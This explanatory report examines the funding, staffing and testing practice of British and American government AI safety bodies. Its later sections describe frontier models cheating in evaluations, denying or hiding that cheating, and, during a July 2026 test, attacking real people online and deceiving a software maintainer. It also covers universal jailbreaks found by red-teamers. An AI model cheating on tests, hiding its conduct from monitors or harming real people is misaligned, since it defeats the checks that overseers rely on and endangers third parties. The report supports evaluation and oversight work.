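# Do Government AI Safety Bodies Need Public Funding and Technical Staff to Be Credible, and Do They Change What Developers Release?

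## What are government AI safety bodies, and what would make one credible?

Government AI safety bodies are public organisations that test advanced AI models and advise governments on what those models can do, how people might misuse them and how well their developers have guarded against misuse. Most date from 2023 or later. The two best known are the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom (UK AISI) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States. Neither issues licences, and both depend largely on companies voluntarily giving them access to their models.

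ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. American testing of AI models began with voluntary agreements under President Biden, in which the leading companies promised to share details of their models with a new government unit and follow its guidelines.

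### The bodies and their changes of name

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted the institute to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and not to work on questions of bias and free speech.

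The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI systems before and after their public release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and funds research into remedies. Its work is still broader than the word "security" suggests. Its researchers study cyber misuse, but also whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether they could copy themselves or escape control, and how they might sway people's views.

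The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute worked with companies on evaluation and standards, and members of both parties thought it important, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The May 2025 article described a Trump administration plan that would have kept "Safety" in the name and left most of the institute's duties in place.

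Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's announcement, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would stay within the agency and be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. By March 2026, NIST (2026) had given the centre five areas of focus: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing models before release fits under secure deployment, but NIST did not list it by name.

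The centre most probably took its third name between 29 September and 12 October 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. NIST edited its general page on the field, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. By 12 October the centre's new name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

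The centre's mission changed less than its name. The description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same sentence as the 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Staff are to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They are also to examine foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last duty fits poorly with the testing, because the same small office must examine American companies' products and defend them abroad.

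The executive branch chose all three of the American centre's names. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can rename the centre or change its purpose on its own.

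The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 as a regulator. The office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Several other countries founded smaller institutes in 2024. Japan's institute writes guidance on how to evaluate models and probe them for weaknesses. Singapore's is hosted by a university and researches testing methods, with attention to how models behave in different languages. Canada's mainly funds and coordinates research, and South Korea's, which is part of a state research institute, studies and evaluates risks.

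Many of these bodies belong to an international network. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, also dropping the word "safety". The technical work has continued despite the name changes. NIST's record of the American centre's output includes a joint test of an unreleased model with the British institute from when both had "Safety" in their names, and further joint work after both had dropped it.

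### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so older models lose the label as newer ones overtake them. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model. Pre-deployment testing is testing by an outside body before general release, while the developer can still easily change the model or its protections.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can complete a simulated cyberattack. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines as essentially standardised tests for AI. Testers often also want to measure "uplift", which is how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows. A model that recites textbook facts gives a chemist no uplift, but it may give a novice a good deal.

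Safeguards are the measures meant to stop misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and controlling who may open an account. They are separate from the model's capability, which is what DualChem, a benchmark described by FedScoop, measures. Scale AI built DualChem with the American centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which got about half of the questions right; the best models got about two thirds.

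In the same exercise, models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A tester who reported only the accuracy figures would have missed this. Both results matter for public safety because a model becomes more dangerous if its knowledge grows while its safeguards stay the same.

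A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might wrap the request in a fictional story or break it into innocent-looking pieces. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests, and it is more serious because its discoverer can share it with people who have no jailbreaking skill.

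A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published when the model is released. The public often first learns from it that a government body tested the model, but the developer decides how much of the outside testers' work to include.

Most government testing relies on voluntary agreements, under which a developer lets a body test its models without being legally required to. An agreement may specify what the testers can see, for how long, and what they can publish. An obvious weakness is that the developer helps set the terms of its own testing.

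### Competence, independence and access

Credibility here means well-founded trust in a body's findings. It differs from reputation, since people may believe a poor laboratory or ignore a good one. Trust is well founded when the testers have the competence to test well, the independence to report what they find, and access to the right system.

A competent body needs staff who can write new tests as well as run existing ones, and who can tell a model's real failure from a fault in the test. Without them, its results will be unreliable. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, scoring well on questions they have in effect seen before. Governments therefore need their own tests that no model has seen. Scale sells testing and so has an interest in the point, but the reasoning is sound, because a high score on a leaked exam is weak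 evidence of ability.

Testers need to be independent of both the developer, which would like a clean result, and their own government, which may want to protect a national industry or punish a company it dislikes. Some critics of the American centre worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, ABC News reported in November 2026.

A government body needs more access from the developer to assess a closed model than an open-weight one. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, so CAISI could assess it without asking Z.ai for anything. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or approves, and outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. The AI Security Institute therefore counts early access to models and a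 privileged view of how companies develop them among its resources, alongside its money and computing power.

A safety body can be competent and independent but still lack the access it needs. In an invented example, a small country sets up an institute with thirty staff, several of whom have spent their careers breaking into computer systems. The treasury pays for it, and no minister sees its reports in advance. A developer lets the staff test its new model, Heron, for four days, but only through the public chat page. They fail to make Heron plan a cyberattack, and they publish that result. The work is honest and skilled, but readers can learn little from it. Heron may be unable to plan an attack, or the chat page's filters may have blocked the staff but would not stop a criminal who had four months to get past them.

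The developer then offers two months of access with the filters switched off, provided that its lawyers approve the final report. The staff now have good access but are no longer independent, because nobody outside can tell whether a clean report means that the staff found nothing or that the lawyers removed something. Suppose the developer drops this condition too. The staff report publicly that they found a universal jailbreak, and the finding is credible, but the developer still releases Heron on the planned date without fixing the fault.

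The institute still lacks the legal power to enforce its findings. That power does not make a finding more accurate, and a government can have plenty of it without any credible testers. For example, a minister in a neighboring country might ban Heron after reading an alarming newspaper article. The ban would change the release, but whether it was justified would be a matter of luck.

### Degrees of influence and the two claims

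Influence means a change in a developer's conduct that would not have happened without the body. The four degrees of influence below are ordered roughly by how much they burden the developer. Each could have other causes, so the fact that a change came after a government test is weak evidence of influence on its own.

| Degree | What the developer does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
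| Access | Gives the body a model to test | A wish for good publicity or free expert help |
| Repair | Fixes a fault that the body reported | The developer's own staff, or another outside tester, had already found it |
| Practice | Changes how it tests its models | Pressure from rivals, customers or new laws |
| Release | Delays, narrows or withdraws a release | Commercial reasons, the developer's own caution, or an order from elsewhere in government |

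A developer narrows a release by offering the model to fewer customers, in fewer countries or with some abilities switched off. A body need not achieve the degrees in order. For example, a single alarming result might delay a release at a company whose testing habits never change. The degrees also differ in how much evidence they leave. Developer and tester may both be glad to announce an access agreement or a repair, but a delay is harder to see because the developer may not have announced a release date.

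The release row needs particular care when both a government and its testers act. The United States restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026. Such restrictions are evidence of a government's power over releases, but they count as influence by the testing centre only if its work affected the decision.

The first claim is that a government safety body needs public money and technical staff to be credible. The case for staff is fairly direct, since a body's competence depends on the people who work there. The case for public money is less direct, because money is a means and could help or hurt credibility. It can pay for specialists and computing and keep a body from depending on developers' fees, but it also makes the body dependent on the politicians who grant it. Because the claim is that public money is necessary, one well-trusted tester that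 managed without it would be strong evidence against that part of the claim. Money and staff could also be necessary but not sufficient, as the Heron case suggests.

The other claim is that credible bodies change what developers release. This could be false even if the first claim is true, because developers might ignore the findings of excellent testers. Comparing Britain and the United States would be a weak test of either claim, even though the UK institute has £66 million a year and the American centre $10 million. Most of the leading developers are American companies, and the US government can put pressure on them that the British government cannot. If the American centre turned out to have more effect on releases, the reason might be that pressure rather than the quality of its tests.

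## What does testing a frontier model involve, and why does it take specialists?

A government test of a frontier model begins with a negotiation and ends with a report to the developer. Most of the work is writing tasks, running the model on them many times and reading what it did. UK AISI has described its cybersecurity tests in some detail, which shows what each stage requires of testers.

### Agreeing access and choosing the threat

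The testers and the developer first agree on which version of the model to test. A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and these can differ a good deal in ability. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI gave UK AISI two checkpoints. One was representative of the version it meant to launch, and the other refused fewer requests about cyberattacks. A team that did not know to ask for the second would be unsure, as in the first test of Heron, whether the model was refusing a task or was unable to do it.

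Testers cannot check everything that a general-purpose model can do, so they must also choose which dangers to look for. To choose well, they need to know what holds real attackers back. If would-be poisoners already have the recipe but fail in the laboratory, a test of textbook chemistry measures the wrong thing. State testers have an advantage here, as AISI argued in October 2024, because they can build national-security information into their tests. They need staff with security clearance to use that information. A team without such staff can still test models, but it has to guess at the threat from public sources.

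### Building the tasks

UK AISI's basic cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, the flag. The institute tested GPT-5.5 on 95 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks require skills such as working out what a compiled program does, exploiting errors in how software handles memory, and attacking cryptography.

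Single puzzles don't test whether a model can carry out many connected steps without losing track, which is much of what makes a real intrusion hard. UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network with around 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

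Estimates like that one are a weak point, because a score means little until the testers know how hard the tasks are for people. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were solving nearly all of the six, so the set could no longer show how much more a better model might do. Testing teams have to keep building harder tasks, because a set bought once and reused will soon be too easy to measure further progress.

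Checks in biology are slower. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. As a human baseline, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. For longer tasks, the model writes a laboratory procedure and an automated judge marks it out of ten. Scientists then carried out some of the procedures in a laboratory to find out whether a high mark meant that the procedure worked. A team of programmers without a laboratory could produce the marks but could not check them this way.

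### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends heavily on what the testers let it use. They usually place it in a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, search for information and keep track of long tasks. On one public set of programming problems in late 2024, the average success rate was almost 40% higher with the best scaffolds than with a minimal one.

Computing power matters at least as much. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers cap how many a model may use on each attempt. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks could be solved only with a cap of ten million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that one recent model could reliably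 complete from about 40 minutes of expert work to about four hours.

A low token limit can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A government that had set its warning threshold at 20% would get no warning from the two-million-token test. The problem also grows over time, because newer models make better use of a high token limit than older ones.

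Giving a model more computing power during a test does not always improve its score much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics but weaker ones elsewhere. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual computing allowance. They recommend publishing a curve of success against computing power instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

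The computing is fairly cheap. With the 50-million-token cap, an average attempt at a cyber task cost UK AISI around $10 in early 2026, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost about $4,750 at that average. Newer models, long ranges and laboratory work raise the cost, but on these figures the tokens for a cyber test cost far less than the salaries of the people who design it, run it and check the results.

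### What two successes in ten can show

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at UK AISI's expert-level tasks, The Decoder reported. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 68.6%, OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%. These percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts per model. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, a difference too small to rank them.

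In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports a slightly lower UK AISI figure of 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points. The 105 attempts behind it were not independent, because a model that solves a puzzle once will probably solve it again. Five tries at one puzzle therefore give the testers much less information than one try at each of five puzzles. An analyst who treated the attempts as independent would publish a margin of only about nine points.

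The results on The Last Ones are less certain still. GPT-5.5 completed the whole simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an observed success rate of 20%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate p in n attempts it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. GPT-5.5 might complete the attack once in 17 tries or every other time, and ten attempts cannot settle which.

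Successive publications gave different counts for the same range, and the intervals show how little weight the differences will bear.

| Model | Where the count appeared | Attacks completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Decoder, from UK AISI's evaluation | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
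| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Decoder, from UK AISI's evaluation | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | UK AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

Even the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's increase from three completions to six is weak evidence on its own that it was stronger. If the two checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which gave UK AISI better evidence because no model had completed that range before.

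Ten attempts are more useful for showing that a task is possible than for measuring how often the model succeeds. One legitimate completion shows that GPT-5.5 can carry out all 32 steps unaided, and for security that may matter more than the exact rate, because an attacker can try again. At a true success rate of 20%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 89%. At 6%, near the bottom of the interval, it would still be 46%. These figures apply only if a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which was true in the simulation but would not be on a network where a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

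Failure in all ten attempts is much harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 never completed the range, but a model that succeeds 10% of the time would also fail all ten attempts in about 35% of such tests. An inexperienced team might well report that such a model could not complete the range. Estimating a success rate near 20% to within ten percentage points would take about 60 attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens.

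### Reading transcripts for errors and cheating

Every attempt produces a transcript, a log of the model's reasoning and actions that can run to dozens of pages. When AISI researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts from their own tests, they found refusals and tool-use faults, either of which can make a model score below its actual ability.

Cheating has the opposite effect. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to take a shortcut to the goal. Common forms included looking up answers online and attacking systems outside the test. All five models that the researchers checked tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6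 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures because the researchers' automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often.

GPT-5.5's expert-level score shows how much undetected cheating could distort a result. If 12 of its 105 attempts (11.4%) had been successful cheats, counted among its 75 successes, a team that never read the transcripts would publish a score of 71.4%. A team that caught the cheats would report 60% if it counted them as failures, or 67.7% (63 of the remaining 93) if it excluded those runs. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about four times GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview.

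UK AISI reports no distortion from cheating in its published results. Its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, and as far as they know, no model has cheated without being caught. Outsiders cannot verify this. However, cheating significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Simple ways of catching models that cheat on tests work badly. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when the researchers asked them, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no hint of the cheating in 40% of cases. Recognising cheating in hacking tasks also takes expertise, because the model is supposed to break into things. A reviewer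 who could not have solved the task will struggle to tell a clever solution from a forbidden one.

Testing also produces far more transcripts than people can read without software. After several incidents in 2026 in which its models reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. Testing teams now need people who can build such software and measure how often it misses something, as well as people who can judge what it finds.

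### Testing safeguards and reporting the results

To test safeguards, specialists known as red-teamers attack them as a determined criminal would. They usually measure how much expert effort it takes to break through. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart, though its testers found weaknesses in every system they tried. The testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. This measure depends on the attackers as much as on the model, so if a weak team gives up after a day, the result mainly reflects the team's lack of skill.

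The findings then go to the developer and, according to the UK government, to national security partners and other countries' institutes. Writing them up takes judgement about how broad a conclusion each result supports. UK AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own, once given access. It did not claim more because the simulation had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

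The institute was similarly careful in interpreting failures. Its second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and neither GPT-5.5 nor the earlier Mythos Preview could complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself. The newer checkpoint completed the range within weeks.

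OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives scores and margins for UK AISI's cyber tests but describes CAISI's cyber findings only in words. CAISI's specialists probed the model by hand and noticed a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI model. Without numbers, readers cannot tell how this finding compares with UK AISI's results.

### The incident of July 2026

Good testers can still lose control of a test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation made up of 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents went outside the limits of the test and took actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

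In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the problem in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. The access let them fetch tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agents' full ability. These choices made the test realistic but also dangerous.

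Most of the causes the institute lists are failures of test design. The agents' instructions did not specify how they could use the internet, an omission OpenAI (2026) also noted. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the security team noticed the behaviour only three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system.

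UK AISI also had a warning, described in its cheating study published on 21 July. A model given a task that a configuration error had made impossible ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The institute tightened its security after that case. But by its own account, it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its staff knew how models behaved when a task could not be solved, but the institute seems to have been weak at turning that knowledge into rules for the next test.

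The institute's response was more reassuring. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, reviewed all 122, and published an account on 4 August that criticised the institute itself. They did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the discovery, which is slow if a developer may need to act. OpenAI has since said it will review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

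Private testers made similar mistakes that summer. Irregular meant to run its tests offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment. One tester's error can therefore lead a developer to suspend access for others. A body that can draw out a model's full ability must also be able to contain the model, so it needs network engineers and security staff as well as people who write tests.

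After the incident, researchers also had to find out why the model had behaved as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model through it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that it is in a simulation.

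UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) set a stricter standard for its test environments, requiring them to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

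## How much public money do these bodies have, and how secure is it?

Live monitoring, secure test environments and the engineers to run them cost money, which the British and American governments provide. UK AISI has a published budget until spring 2030, but in early December 2026 the American centre could count on funding only until 11 December.

### Britain's flat budget

UK AISI had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), plans to give it £60 million a year for the next four years to "maintain current operations". DSIT's total research budget will rise faster than inflation over the same period. Of the nine programmes DSIT lists, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research will get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26.

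A fixed sum also buys less each year as prices rise. DSIT gives no inflation rate, but the Bank of England aims for 2%. At that rate, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025/26, 16% less than the institute had that year. The cash cut accounts for nine percentage points of the loss and inflation for seven. At 3% inflation, the loss would be 19%.

General inflation may understate the problem, because the institute mainly buys specialist labour. If the cost of a specialist rose by 5% a year, a sum that paid for 100 people in 2026/27 would pay for 86 in 2029/30.

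DSIT also describes the figures in its plan as a guide. It can move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and cut work that does not deliver what DSIT expected. If UK AISI underspent because it was slow to fill its posts, it could lose part of its £60 million to another programme.

### America's yearly sums

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, "up to $10,000,000", sets a maximum but no minimum, whereas the same passage directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research as a whole.

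The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The loan added about $5 million a year in 2025 and 2026, which is why some accounts put the 2026 budget at $15 million. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists the loan as fully paid out and 20% repaid. If NIST must repay the remaining $8 million from the centre's own budget, that would take most of a year's appropriation.

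The Trump administration requested $27 million for 2027. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, this would add $16 million to an existing base of $11 million and create 34 posts. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) gave the total as $28 million, apparently because it also counted an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work.

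The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) shows that the request containing this increase would cut NIST's total budget by 53.8%. Two thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added, but even excluding these, NIST's budget would fall by 28%. NIST, the centre's parent agency, might then be less able to lend it staff or cover a shortfall.

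Congress has not yet enacted a full-year budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the Commerce, Justice, Science spending bill by 32 votes to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), and the Senate committee has drafted its own. President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026), which extends current spending through 11 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*).

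The centre is therefore running at its 2026 rate of about $10 million a year. If it spent the loan on schedule, it began the 2027 fiscal year with a third less money than the year before, while the request to more than double its budget was pending in Congress.

### Why the published ratios differ

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that of the American centre. In November, ABC News put it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counted half of the loan and ABC News did not.

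The two also seem to have used British figures from different years. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. The current £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Eight to one is the better figure for late 2026, because the loan was due to run out by September. If Congress granted the full $27 million, the ratio would fall to about three to one.

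The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That figure is hard to reproduce. The same calculation gives roughly $350 million, using rounded totals of £1.3 trillion for British public spending and $7 trillion for American federal spending.

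### What would a fully equipped centre cost?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) also estimated the cost of two versions of the American centre, based on the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests, write baseline standards and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. An equipped centre would cost $84 million and could do all the assigned tasks, including frequently testing many more models, working with intelligence agencies on foreign AI, and taking a leading role in international standards.

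In the $84 million version, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million, and running tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries costs $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government costs $3.5 million. Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing make up the rest.

IFP sets computing costs at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million. At UK AISI's early-2026 average of about $10 per attempt, that would pay for more than half a million attempts at cyber tasks.

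IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. At that rate, the centre's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people, with no money left for computing or outside contracts. Adding IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing raises the cost per employee to about $454,000 and reduces the number to 22.

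NIST's budget request can be used to test these figures, because it lists the salary of every new post and the other spending that would go with it.

| What the cost per full-time employee includes | Cost | Staff for $10 million | Staff for $27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits only (NIST) | $203,000 | 49 | 132 |
| Pay, benefits and internal running costs (IFP) | $350,000 | 28 | 77 |
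| The same, plus overheads, contracts and computing (IFP) | $454,000 | 22 | 59 |
| All spending in the requested increase (NIST) | $642,000 | 15 | 42 |

NIST plans to pay staff less than IFP assumes, and nearly all the new posts carry a salary of either $143,913 or $169,279. IFP acknowledges that its single rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. However, NIST would spend more on non-staff costs per employee than IFP allows. Pay and benefits make up less than a third of the requested increase, and most of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, communications and equipment.

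The $642,000 figure is probably higher than the long-run cost, because some of the equipment is a one-off purchase and NIST expected the 34 posts to provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year. The figure of 49 employees is unrealistic because they would have nothing to test models with. IFP's estimate of 28 is a reasonable rough guide, though a little high for a centre that also has to buy computing.

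IFP also assumes, less plausibly, that a finished set of tests will last for many years without major updates, so that the engineers who wrote it can move to other work. UK AISI's longest cyber tasks were already too easy for the best models by May 2026, so an American centre would have to keep its test builders, and its costs would not fall as IFP expects.

However, $84 million is the cost of everything in the action plan, and a centre could test models credibly without leading the world on standards. IFP assigns $52 million to specific tasks, including about $38 million for building and running tests, writing standards and monitoring the field.

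IFP made its estimate to persuade the government to spend more. It published the figures with advice on how Congress and the administration could find the money, including through a foundation that could take private donations. It also signed an April 2026 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urging House appropriators to increase funding for NIST's AI work. However, IFP consulted evaluation organisations and published its method, so others can check its calculations. Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of about $100 million a year has no comparable breakdown. FedScoop reported that Obernolte withdrew an amendment for that amount and said it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need.

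### How the terms of funding affect the work

After the president signs an American appropriation, NIST must draft a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office must review it, and Congress must approve it before the money reaches the testers. According to Gates and Szakal, the executive branch was still reviewing the 2026 plan in mid-June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year.

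NIST does not automatically lose unspent money at the end of the year. It carried $81 million in its main research account from 2025 into 2026. Not knowing how much will come next is a bigger problem for managers. A director who may have $10 million or $27 million next year cannot safely offer 34 people permanent jobs. Stopgap funding laws keep existing staff employed but usually do not let agencies start new programmes. Candidates can see this uncertainty too, and those with the right skills have other offers.

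Uncertain funding also hurts long projects. Building a cyber range or checking laboratory procedures can take months, and the work is of little use if the money stops halfway. A sensible manager will therefore choose smaller projects that finish within the year, even if larger ones would reveal more about the models.

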